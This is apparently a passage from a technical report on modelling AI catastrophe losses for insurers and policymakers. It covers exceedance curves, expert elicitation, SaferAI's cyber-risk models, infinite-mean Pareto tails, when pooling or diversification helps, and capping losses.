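| Coding agent adds the same security flaw to many products | 70 | 10,000 × $0.8m | $8bn | 1 in 100 | $56m |
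| AI agents spread ransomware across several industries | 20 | 60,000 × $0.5m | $30bn | 1 in 333 | $60m |
| Payment agents at many banks fail together | 8 | 200,000 × $0.5m | $100bn | 1 in 1,000 | $80m |
| AI-run attack shuts down several power grids | 2 | 1,000,000 × $0.5m | $500bn | 1 in 5,000 | $100m |

The fifth column is the *exceedance curve*, which gives the yearly probability of losses above each amount. To calculate it, the modeller adds up rates from the bottom of the table. A cost of $30 billion or more can come from any of the last three events, whose rates add up to 30 per 10,000 years, or 1 in 333. (Two events could fall in the same year, but at these rates that hardly changes the result.)

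The catalogue roughly follows the running example, in which the 1-in-100-year loss is $7.5 billion and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $133 billion. But the running example has an infinite mean, while the catalogue's mean is $379 million a year. Each event adds more to the mean than the one above it, so the mean depends heavily on where the modeller stopped adding events.

Suppose a colleague proposes a seventh event, a collapse of electricity, payments and food supply on several continents that costs $50 trillion and happens once in 100,000 years. This adds $500 million to the mean, more than doubling it to $879 million. The chance of losing $500 billion or more rises only from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 4,800, and the chances of exceeding smaller losses rise by an even smaller proportion. If the colleague thinks once in 10,000 years is more realistic, the mean becomes $5.4 billion, 14 times the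 original figure. We could not use any record of AI losses to distinguish between the two rates.

### Insurers' scenarios

CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, has a catalogue of cyber catastrophes. It describes each by an attacker, the attacker's methods, a shared technology through which the damage spreads, and the resulting losses. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum extend this scheme because AI can cause losses without an attacker, even when it works as designed. They sort AI events into six families, including bad automated decisions, physical accidents and failures in the AI supply chain. Their examples range from a consultancy's partial refund for a A$440,000 report, which contained invented citations, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A supply-chain failure occurred in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model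 Fable 5 three days after release. The model didn't return until July 1.

The six families don't yet have rates or modelled losses. The intensity stage will be difficult because, as Laux and colleagues point out, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but not what the company uses it for. A three-day outage is a nuisance for a company that uses AI to draft emails, but much more serious for one that uses it to approve payments.

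Specialists also disagree about whether AI creates new kinds of large event or mostly makes existing ones more frequent. One specialist quoted in *Actuarial Review*, a magazine for actuaries, doesn't think language models hit a thousand organisations at once, but warns that an attacker who can carry out 100 attacks a week instead of 10 could have a similar effect. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats many businesses' reliance on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem, because one fault could produce claims at many insurers at once.

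These two views imply different curves. If AI multiplied every rate in the table by ten, the mean would rise tenfold and the 1-in-100-year loss would go from $8 billion to $100 billion, but the tail index would stay the same. Concentration can make the worst years far worse without changing the mean. If a hundred businesses each have an independent 1% chance of losing $10 million each year, the expected total is $10 million a year, and they will almost certainly never all lose money in the same year. If they all depend on one model with a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected total is the same, but they lose $1 billion together once a century on average.

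*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, proposes an insurance system with eight components, one of which is catastrophe modelling. It treats the most extreme scenarios separately, as "AI CAT". These include attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that Trout and colleagues estimate a severe AI event could cause about $100 billion in direct losses. Wider costs could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. Similarly, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, they restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

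Rosanes describes the $100 billion figure as a scenario, not a forecast, and notes that AIUC, the company behind the report, has a commercial interest in AI insurance. A modeller would also need a yearly rate for the scenario to place it on an exceedance curve.

CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* describes a survey in which 144 people in the Lloyd's market, nearly all of them underwriters, rated AI scenarios by plausibility and size. They expected the greatest potential impact in professional indemnity, which covers claims over bad professional work. Such ratings help an insurer decide which scenarios to model first.

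The nearest example of a scenario with both rates and losses is Lloyd's 2023 scenario of a cyberattack on a major payment system, which did not involve AI. It has three levels of severity, with yearly probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023), the world economy would lose between $2.6 trillion and $16 trillion over five years, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. The $3.5 trillion figure is thus an average over attacks that succeed. If the three levels are separate events, the yearly chance of one happening is 3.94%, and the expected loss is about $138 billion a year.

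These numbers also imply a tail index α of about 1.9 (ln 33/ln 6.2), since losses grow by a factor of about 6.2 from the mildest level to the most extreme while the chance of reaching them falls by a factor of 33. This tail is much lighter than that of cyber losses, for which measured α is 0.6 to 0.7, but it may still be reasonable for losses this large. With α = 0.7 and the same starting point, the loss with a 0.12% chance of being reached would be about $380 trillion, more than three years of world output.

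### SaferAI's risk models

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI scenarios comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its general approach. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

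expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

One of the nine risk models covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, there are 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. They put the chance of success at 6.4% per attempt and the harm at $0.8 million per success, which gives an expected harm of about $102 million a year.

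Most of these inputs come from rough estimates. Murray and colleagues get ten gangs by starting with 700 partners of ransomware groups, assuming that 200 are gangs of the right size and that 80 of those attack businesses of the right size, and continuing down to the few that both steal and encrypt data and get in through software flaws. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of completing nine steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, which range from 50% to 90%. They had three estimates of attempts per gang (150, 350 and 400) and chose 200 because they trusted the lowest most.

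Murray and colleagues then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could complete a given task on a hacking benchmark. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited answered for the ransomware scenario. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of five different experts.

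Murray and colleagues also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly harm was $103 million and the 95th percentile was $1.75 billion. With AI that could complete every task on the benchmarks, the figures were $196 million and $2.9 billion. The human experts expected far larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

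The distribution describes uncertainty about the *average* yearly harm. Given what the simulated experts believed, that average has a 5% chance of exceeding $1.75 billion. This is not the same as a 1-in-20-year loss, because an exceedance curve would also need to show how much harm varies from one year to the next.

For quantities such as harm per attack, Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. This choice rules out an infinite mean whatever the experts believe, because every factor has a maximum and so their product does too. The mean still depends heavily on the maximum. With a minimum near zero and a most likely cost of $0.65 million, raising the maximum from $2 million to $20 million increases the mean from about $0.8 million to $3.8 million. A fitting procedure chooses this maximum to match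 the experts' plausible ranges; the experts don't state it themselves.

Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions to rule out impossible values, but they acknowledge that harm per attack probably has a fat tail and suggest modelling that tail separately. If that tail had the index measured for cyber losses, the expected yearly harm would be infinite.

Some critics doubt that breaking the problem into factors helps. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better. SaferAI conceded in its reply that some experts found the benchmark tasks barely relevant to the steps they had to estimate. It also agreed that loss of control over AI is a very different problem from nuclear safety, where this kind of modelling has a long history. Breaking the problem into factors does at least show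 where two experts disagree, which can't be seen from their overall probabilities of catastrophe alone.

### Asking experts for points on the curve

Surveys that ask about outcomes directly give points on an exceedance curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, the median chance by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid.

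If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2050, the smaller event has about a 4% chance each year and the catastrophe has between a 0.04% and a 0.2% chance. The catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, 16 million times the smaller event's threshold of 50 deaths, yet the experts consider it only about 20 to 100 times less likely. A power law through the two points would have a tail index between 0.2 and 0.3, which means a far heavier tail than any in the table of measured indices. The comparison is rough because the smaller event can also qualify through damage alone, but the experts clearly didn't extrapolate from accidents to catastrophes. They presumably had a separate mechanism in mind for the largest event, such as a loss of control, and data on smaller losses would not reveal its rate.

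Estimates also depend on the wording of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Its 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of their much milder event by 2031 at no more than 25%.

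The two panels might agree more than this suggests. The 18 risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several of them. Some experts in the Delphi study may also have added up losses over five years instead of imagining a single event. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion in five years. To get a point for an exceedance curve, a modeller has to ask experts about losses from a single event or in a single year.

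### How a formula can create an infinite mean

Catastrophe modellers often replace a list of events with a formula that relates losses to an uncertain parameter. The formula alone can produce an infinite mean loss, even if the parameter stays within a narrow range.

Suppose the loss is C·(a_c − a)^(−k), where a is the uncertain parameter and a_c a critical value at which the loss becomes infinite. The loss exceeds x when a is within a distance (C/x)^(1/k) of a_c. If a has a positive probability density p just below a_c, the chance of this for large x is

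P(loss exceeds x) ≈ p·(C/x)^(1/k)

This is a power law with tail index α = 1/k, so the mean is infinite if k is 1 or more. The earlier example of dividing 1 by a uniform random number is the case k = 1.

Feedback leads to the same formula. Suppose each unit of progress in AI speeds up AI research enough to produce a further f units. Those produce f² more, so the total multiplier is 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) if f is below 1. Here k = 1 and the critical value is f = 1. If an analyst knows only that f is between 0 and 1 and treats it as uniform, the median multiplier is 2 and the mean is infinite. If the harm grows with the square of the multiplier, k is 2 and the tail index falls to 0.5. If it grows with the square root, the tail index is 2 and the mean harm is finite.

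The result depends on how likely f is to be very close to 1. If the analyst stops the uniform distribution at 0.9, the mean multiplier is 2.6; it rises to 4.7 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, while the median hardly changes. If the analyst instead uses a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with density 6f(1 − f), which has the same average f of 0.5 but falls to zero at f = 1, the mean multiplier is exactly 3. No existing data on AI research could distinguish a density that is small at f = 1 from one that is zero there.

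A normal distribution for f brings a different problem. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, f exceeds 1 in 0.6% of draws. The sum then grows without limit, but the formula 1/(1 − f) returns a negative number. A simulation that uses the formula will average huge positive and huge negative multipliers, and like the Cauchy distribution, the result has no mean at all. (Growth models that reach infinity in finite time raise a related problem for AI's benefits.)

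Real feedback takes time, so only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and the mean is finite. After n rounds, the total is 1 + f + … + fⁿ, which can't exceed n + 1 when f is at most 1. With f uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n + 1), which is 3.6 after 20 rounds and 7.5 after 1,000. An analyst who can say how many rounds fit into the period of interest therefore gets a usable estimate that isn't very sensitive to the exact number of rounds.

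### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier tries to derive heavy-tailed AI losses from a model in which a system crosses a threshold. The system stays in a safe state while a control parameter a, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks, is below a critical value a_c. Above a_c, the system jumps to a harmful state x, and the loss depends on the size of x, for instance as |x|^p. Perrier calls the control parameter α, but this report uses α for the tail index.

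The worked example is a *fold*, one of the standard forms in catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. The system settles where a potential V has a local minimum, as a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. Perrier uses V = x³ − ax. Its slope, 3x² − a, is zero at x = √(a/3) and x = −√(a/3), and only the positive one is a minimum. The critical value is a = 0, and the minimum approaches x = 0 as a falls to that value. The harmful state and the loss are therefore both close to zero just above the threshold. The loss grows as a increases, but it doesn't diverge at the threshold. Below the threshold the potential has no minimum, so the example also lacks the safe state that the argument starts from.

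This conflicts with Perrier's theorem, which assumes that the loss exceeds a large amount y exactly when a exceeds a_c by some margin, and that the margin shrinks to zero as y grows. In the fold example with a loss of x², the loss is a/3, so it exceeds y when a exceeds 3y, and the margin grows with y. If the margin did shrink to zero, the probability of a loss above y would approach the probability of crossing the threshold, so losses would exceed every finite amount with that probability. But the theorem also derives a Pareto tail, in which the probability of a loss above y falls to zero as y grows.

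A Pareto tail therefore needs a further assumption. The control parameter itself could have a power-law tail, in which case the loss in the example would have the same tail index and the threshold would not affect it. Alternatively, x could be proportional to (a − a_c)^(−m) and so become infinite at the threshold, as Perrier assumes partway through the proof. The derivation in the previous section on formulas then applies with k = mp, and the tail index is 1/(mp).

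This makes the generalized Pareto shape parameter ξ equal to mp, whereas Perrier matches it to 1/(mp). The difference can determine whether the mean is finite. With m = ½ and p = 1, the correct tail index is 2, which gives a finite mean, but Perrier's version gives ½ and an infinite mean. The assumption is also odd for AI, because it implies that damage is greatest just past the threshold and smaller well beyond it.

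Perrier's practical advice doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. In the model, a catastrophic loss can occur only if the control parameter crosses the threshold, so the chance of catastrophe can't exceed the chance of crossing. Developers who can identify such a parameter and keep it well below the threshold therefore reduce the risk.

### Using a curve whose tail is an assumption

Since losses are never negative, the mean of the events in a catalogue is a lower bound on the mean of all losses, as long as the listed rates and costs are right. A modeller can therefore show that a precaution is worth buying without estimating the tail. In the table, better code review that halved the rate of the shared security flaw would save $28 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that, whatever the modeller believes about a seventh event.

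This test can't settle whether to adopt a measure aimed at the seventh event itself. Cutting the rate of the $50 trillion collapse by a tenth saves $50 million a year if the original rate is once in 100,000 years, $500 million if it is once in 10,000 and $5 million if it is once in a million. The curve can't show which rate is correct, but it does show that the decision depends on that rate.

The lower bound also fails for measures that move risk into the tail. Suppose every business switched to the single most reliable model provider, and this halved the rates of the first three events in the table. That would save $69 million a year. If the switch also raised the rate of the $50 trillion collapse from once in 100,000 years to once in 80,000, it would add $125 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who looked only at the six listed events would miss this increase and recommend the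 switch.

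## What pooling does to infinite-mean losses and gains

Moving every business to a single model provider goes against the usual advice to spread risks, and insurance depends on that advice being sound. In the earlier example, 100 businesses each have an independent 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If they split all their losses equally, each still pays $100,000 a year on average, but its chance of paying more than $500,000 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. In a larger pool, each share would be even closer to $100,000, by the law of large numbers, so an insurer can cover the businesses for a premium not far above that.

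Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, explains why this works for any losses with a finite mean. If each member instead drew one of the hundred losses at random and paid all of it, the average payment would equal the equal share, whatever the losses turned out to be. Sharing equally therefore removes the randomness of the draw without changing the mean, which any risk-averse person should prefer. If the mean is infinite, this argument no longer applies, and sharing can make large payments more likely.

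### The tail of an average

The average of n independent Pareto losses exceeds a very large amount x almost only when one of them exceeds nx by itself, because two enormous losses at once are much rarer than one. Any of the n losses could be the enormous one, so

P(average > x) ≈ n · (θ/(nx))^α = n^(1−α) · (θ/x)^α

The last factor, (θ/x)^α, is the chance that a single loss exceeds x. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of an extreme loss by n^(1−α). For n = 100, that chance rises by a factor of about 2.5 (100^0.2) when α = 0.8 and falls to a tenth (100^(−0.5)) when α = 1.5.

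A member of the pool pays only a hundredth of each loss but is exposed to a hundred times as many losses. A loss has to reach $10 trillion to cost the member $100 billion. At α = 1.5, a loss that size is a thousand times rarer than one of $100 billion, which more than offsets the hundredfold increase in number. At α = 0.8, it is only 40 times rarer, so the member is worse off.

Suppose 100 companies each face an independent copy of the running example. Without pooling, each company has about a 1 in 800 chance of paying more than $100 billion in a year. If the companies share all losses equally, each company's chance rises to about 1 in 320. Pooling also makes ordinary years less calm, because the chance of paying nothing in a year falls from 95% to 0.6%.

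### A penalty at every amount

The formula above is accurate only for very large losses. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved something much stronger. Take two or more independent losses X₁, …, Xₙ with the same Pareto distribution and α at or below 1, and any positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1. Then, for every x above the minimum loss θ,

P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

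The weighted average is *stochastically larger* than a single loss, meaning it is more likely to exceed any given amount. A version of the theorem also covers losses that occur only after a rare trigger, as in the running example.

The proof is short for two losses with α = 1 and θ = 1. Let d = (x − w₁)/w₂. If X₂ is at least d, the average reaches x whatever X₁ is, because X₁ is never below 1. This has probability 1/d. If X₂ is below d, it is still at least 1, so the average reaches x whenever X₁ is at least (x − w₂)/w₁. That has probability w₁/(x − w₂), which is more than w₁/x. The chance that the average reaches x is therefore greater than

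1/d + (1 − 1/d) · w₁/x

This simplifies to 1/x, the chance that a single loss reaches x. With equal weights, for example, the average of two losses reaches 5 in 24% of cases, compared with 20% for a single loss. Induction extends the result to more than two losses. A loss with α below 1 is a loss with α = 1 raised to the power 1/α. This power function curves upwards, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. The average is therefore still at least as likely as a single loss to reach x when α is below 1.

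When the possible outcomes of each option are ranked from best to worst, the pooled loss is larger at every rank. Anyone who prefers smaller losses and judges options only by amounts and probabilities must therefore reject the pool, regardless of how much they dislike risk.

But they need a criterion that can rank the two options. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility typically gets minus infinity for both and so has no preference. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* lists criteria that can rank them, including Value-at-Risk (a quantile of the loss) and the expected utility of a firm with limited liability, which can't lose more than it owns.

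No such theorem can hold for losses with a finite mean, because their average has the same mean as a single loss and so can't be larger at every rank.

The same paper tested for the penalty in real data by combining 1,274 marine insurance losses with the costs of fighting 10,915 wildfires, whose estimated tail indices were 0.92 and 0.85 respectively. Assuming the two are independent, each percentile of the combined loss, up to about the 98.5th, was larger than the sum of the same percentiles of the separate losses. Beyond that the comparison reversed, as it has to in any finite sample, because a sample has a largest loss. The penalty appeared without a fitted Pareto distribution, but two datasets can't show how common it is.

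### Gains

The same inequality favours spreading when the payoffs are gains, because a higher chance of exceeding any given amount is then an advantage. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the inequality to compare any two portfolios of independent infinite-mean gains. Making the weights more equal always makes the total stochastically larger, so the best portfolio has equal shares. When gains have a finite mean, only risk-averse investors have a reason to spread their money, but when the mean is infinite, even a gambler who would otherwise put it all on one project should spread it.

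Suppose a fund can back up to 100 AI research projects. Each has a 1% chance of success, and a success multiplies the money invested by a Pareto-distributed factor with θ = 1 and α = 0.8. If the fund backs one project, its chance of multiplying its money at least a thousandfold is about 1 in 25,000. If it splits its money equally among all 100, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing everything falls from 99% to 37%.

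The assumption about α has some empirical support, since the measured tail index for returns on some past innovations is below 1. The assumption that returns are proportional to money, so that a hundredth of the money buys a hundredth of the payoff, is more doubtful. It holds for shares in existing companies but not for a training run that costs $50 million and would be useless with half that budget. If projects instead have diminishing returns, the case for spreading money across them is even stronger.

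The projects also have to be roughly independent. Rivalry between them isn't necessarily a problem, because the theorem of Chen, Embrechts and Wang allows some kinds of negative dependence, and they mention innovation races as a possible source of it. But a hundred projects that all rely on the same technical idea are close to being a single bet.

### Why companies would not trade such losses

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* also analyzes a market in which each company starts with one infinite-mean loss, independent of the others, and can pay other companies to take over any fraction of it. In equilibrium, every loss has the same price per unit, and companies at most swap whole losses, which leaves nobody better off. If the losses instead have a finite mean and companies judge risk by expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), there is an equilibrium in which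 each company holds a proportional share of every loss.

Companies can still benefit from selling losses to outside investors who have no such losses of their own and are more tolerant of risk. Each investor takes a share of one loss, which reduces each holder's exposure without adding anyone else's loss to it, so the pooling penalty doesn't arise. In one version of the model, companies and investors each bear a trading cost that grows with the square of the amount they trade. If a company would pay $10 million to be rid of a unit of loss and investors would take it for $5 million, the price is $5.5 million when there are nine investors per company and everyone has the same trading costs. More investors would lower the price and lead companies to sell more of their losses.

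AI developers with independent, infinite-mean losses would therefore do better to sell their risks to investors than to set up a mutual insurance fund.

### Bounded losses and large pools

Because real losses have a ceiling, pooling can help, but only in large enough pools. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) showed that for any number of risks and any disaster level, pooling raises the chance of disaster if the ceiling is high enough. With a given ceiling, adding risks to the pool makes matters worse up to some number and better after that.

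If n companies share Pareto losses equally and each loss has a ceiling C, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* implies that pooling still raises each company's chance of paying more than any given amount up to C/n. If each company has one loss from the running example, with the earlier ceiling of $100 trillion, pooling raises the chance of paying more than $100 billion in any pool of up to 1,000 companies. In a pool of a million, each share would stay close to the mean of $46 billion, so pooling would work as it does in ordinary insurance. Far fewer than 1,000 companies develop the most advanced AI, so for them the ceiling makes little difference to the chance of paying more than $100 billion.

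Pooling makes more difference at higher thresholds. With 100 companies, a share above $2 trillion requires at least two gigantic losses, which happens in less than one case in 10,000. A company that keeps its own loss pays more than $2 trillion in about one case in 440. Whether the pool of 100 is a good idea therefore depends on whether the company is more worried about paying over $100 billion or over $2 trillion. Ibragimov and Walden point out that a consistently risk-averse maximiser of expected utility prefers to pool bounded losses, whatever the size of the pool. A company with limited liability might not, because it doesn't pay for losses beyond the point of bankruptcy.

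If small pools leave insurers worse off and large ones leave them better off, each insurer may wait for the others to join. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden call this kind of failure a "nondiversification trap" in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their model, insurers with limited liability may refuse to cover catastrophes even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully, and a central agency may be able to coordinate them. This would be a reason for governments to help set up a pool for AI catastrophes, but only if there are enough separate risks to make the pool large.

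### Sharing only part of a loss

The theorems above concern *linear* sharing, in which each member takes a fixed percentage of each loss. In *Peer-to-peer risk-sharing schemes with heterogeneity and infinite-mean losses*, Boonen and Chiu (2026) studied pools in which some members have finite-mean Pareto losses and others have infinite-mean ones. Under linear rules, the best arrangement is for the finite-mean members to share equally among themselves and for each infinite-mean member to keep its own loss. A finite-mean member who replaces part of its own loss with part of an infinite-mean loss is worse off at every amount.

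Boonen and Chiu then propose two non-linear rules that split each infinite-mean loss into a finite-mean part, which the pool shares, and a remainder, which stays with the loss's owner. One rule splits the loss at a fixed limit, as ordinary insurance does. With a limit of $10 billion in the running example, the shared part averages $3.9 billion per event. Losses exceed the limit in 16% of events, and the owner pays the excess.

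The remainder still has an infinite mean, so the rule doesn't protect the owner from the worst cases. It does let a company smooth out its more ordinary losses without spreading catastrophes to the other members. Boonen and Chiu say their argument that members with infinite-mean losses benefit is more heuristic than the rest of their analysis.

### How far the penalty extends

Recent work has looked for the penalty in cases other than identical Pareto losses. Vincent's "one-basket theorem" compares a weighted average of independent losses with putting everything on one loss picked at random, and it covers some losses with different distributions. A related result covers averages of St. Petersburg games. Vincent also shows that averaging always raises the chance of exceeding very small amounts, even when means are finite. In the pool of 100 businesses at the start of this section, for example,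 the chance of having to pay something rises from 1% to 63%. The increase extends to all amounts only in the infinite-mean cases.

However, a tail index below 1 doesn't guarantee that pooling is worse at every amount. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (Liu and Mao, 2026) shows that pooling can be worse at every amount for one loss but not for another with the same tail. The paper also constructs losses arriving at random times for which pooling is worse at every amount only over a long enough period. The n^(1−α) formula for extreme losses still holds, because it depends only on the tail.

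### Spreading deployment over several models

Spreading the use of AI over several developers' models changes how large the total loss is likely to be, whereas a sharing agreement changes only who pays for it. Suppose a country that relies on one model divides the same work equally among ten equally dangerous models that fail independently. If a model with a tenth of the work does a tenth of the damage when it fails, the total loss is an average of ten losses. The chance of an extreme total is then 10^(1−α) times what it was, which is 1.6 times at α = 0.8 but 0.63 times at α = 1.2.

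Damage may not be proportional to use, though. If it is instead proportional to a model's share of use raised to some power b, the same derivation gives a factor of n^(1−bα).

| How damage depends on a model's share of use | Factor at α = 0.8 | Factor at α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (b = 0), as when an attacker needs only one model | 10 | 10 |
| In proportion (b = 1), as with wrong refunds | 1.6 | 0.63 |
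| With its square (b = 2), as when other models can take over the work | 0.25 | 0.04 |

*Chance of an extreme total loss with ten models, relative to one.*

The theorem for losses applies only to the middle row, where the effect is modest whether the tail index is above or below 1. How damage scales with use matters much more. Each additional developer adds a source of risk for misuse that needs only one unsafe model, but having alternatives clearly helps with outages. An analyst therefore can't give one answer for "AI risk" as a whole.

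### When the models are not independent

Ten products from ten developers may also all run on the same foundation model. Trout and colleagues' figure of three companies behind more than 80% of deployments suggests this is common. In the extreme case, a fault causes the same loss in all ten products, so the average loss equals the loss from any one of them. Spreading work among the products then doesn't change the risk. With finite-mean losses, the country misses out on the lower risk that spreading would otherwise bring, but with infinite-mean losses it avoids the higher risk.

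More realistically, a shared fault would hurt some businesses more than others. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, represent each loss as R·Yᵢ, where R is a factor common to all businesses and Yᵢ is specific to business i. They had shocks such as natural disasters and pandemics in mind, but R could also be the severity of a fault in a shared model and Yᵢ how much business i relies on that model. They prove that if R has a suitable infinite-mean distribution, pooling still never lowers the chance of a loss above any given amount, whatever the distribution of the Yᵢ.

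The penalty can be much smaller when losses share a common factor than when they are independent. In Miao and colleagues' simulation with 100 losses and α = 0.8, the pooled loss was lower with a common factor than with independent losses at every probability level they plotted. In their model, each loss is the common factor R times its own factor Yᵢ, so a member's share of the pool is R times the average of the Yᵢ. Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of an extreme loss by the mean of (average Y)^0.8 divided by the mean of Y^0.8. In their example the Yᵢ are exponential with mean 1, and this ratio is about 1.07, so pooling makes an extreme loss about 7% more likely, compared with about 150% under independence. The increase is small because R causes most of the extreme losses, and pooling can't average it out.

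Other kinds of dependence can remove the penalty at some loss amounts. Miao and colleagues give an example in which two losses always fall together in either the mildest 80% of outcomes or the worst 20%, but are otherwise unrelated. Pooling then lowers the loss at some probability levels and raises it at others. AI losses might behave like this if most years are calm and an occasional crisis affects everyone. For some weaker forms of dependence, *Fat tails and copulas* finds that pooling extreme losses still stops helping at a tail index of 1.

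None of this makes a shared model safer for an ordinary insurer. Such an insurer has thousands of customers and caps the payout on each policy, so independent failures would average out well. The infinite-mean results are more relevant to a government concerned about society-wide losses from a handful of developers.

Such a government also has to consider the benefits of AI, and neither the theorem for losses nor the one for gains applies when the same decision can bring both. Liu and Mao show that, for a broad class of random processes, pooling can't be worse at every amount and over every period if both sudden gains and sudden losses are possible. If both tails have an index of 0.8, dividing a fixed amount of deployment among 100 independent systems makes an extreme gain and an extreme loss each about 2.5 times as likely. Preferring more money to less isn't enough to determine whether that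 is an improvement.

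## Capping losses and dropping small probabilities

Pooling does not make an infinite mean finite. To get a finite number for a cost-benefit estimate, an analyst has to change the distribution, usually by *truncation*, which means setting a maximum loss or leaving out outcomes below some minimum probability. Either change makes the expected loss in the running example finite, but the result depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

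### How much the ceiling matters

Suppose an analyst counts every loss above a ceiling of M billion dollars as exactly M. In the running example, each event costs at least $1 billion, and each dollar beyond that counts only if the loss gets that far. The chance that it exceeds x is x^(−0.8), so the mean cost per event is

1 + ∫ x^(−0.8) dx, from 1 to M, which equals 5M^0.2 − 4.

For α = 1.2, the same calculation gives a mean loss of 6 − 5M^(−0.2) per event. Multiplying the mean loss per event by the 5% yearly chance of an event gives the expected yearly loss.

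| Ceiling on the loss | α = 0.8 (running example) | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.8bn | $0.24bn |
| $100 trillion | $2.3bn | $0.28bn |
| $10,000 trillion | $6.1bn | $0.29bn |
| None | infinite | $0.30bn |

*Expected loss per year.*

With α = 1.2, almost any high ceiling, or none, gives about the same answer, but with α = 0.8 the choice of ceiling can change the conclusion. At α = 0.8, a programme that cost $4 billion a year and prevented every such event would be worth buying with a ceiling of $10,000 trillion but not with one of $100 trillion.

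Both of those ceilings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what the analyst counts as a loss. One year of world output is a little over $100 trillion. An analyst who also counts deaths, even at $1 million each, has to add $8,000 trillion for the loss of everyone now alive.

Ceilings matter as much for gains as for losses. The earlier example of explosive growth had a tail index of two-thirds. If physical limits stop output at M times its starting level, the expected multiple is 3M^(1/3) − 2. That is 28 if the limit is a thousandfold increase and 298 if it is a millionfold increase. An economist who doesn't know which limit applies is therefore uncertain about the expected benefit by a factor of about ten.

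### Losses with a known maximum

Taleb and Cirillo compare three ways to cut off a tail. The first discards losses above the ceiling and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the running example, with a ceiling of $100 trillion, this gives a mean of $36 billion per event. The second counts larger losses as equal to the ceiling and gives $46 billion, as before. The third, their own method, bends the tail down smoothly as it nears the ceiling and gives $42 billion.

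Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, apply the smooth method to banks. A bank worth $10 billion can't lose $15 billion, although an infinite-mean model fitted to its past losses would give that outcome a positive probability. Their method starts with a minimum loss L and a maximum loss H, and converts each loss Y into a new number Z that has no maximum:

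Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

With L at $1 billion and the maximum H at $100 trillion, the conversion turns a loss of $1 trillion into $1.005 trillion, a loss of $50 trillion into $69 trillion, and a loss of $99 trillion into $461 trillion. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the converted losses, converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale, and computes its mean, which is now finite whatever the tail index. Recorded losses are nearly always far below H, so the conversion barely changes them, and an analyst can reuse a tail index from an earlier estimate that ignored the maximum.

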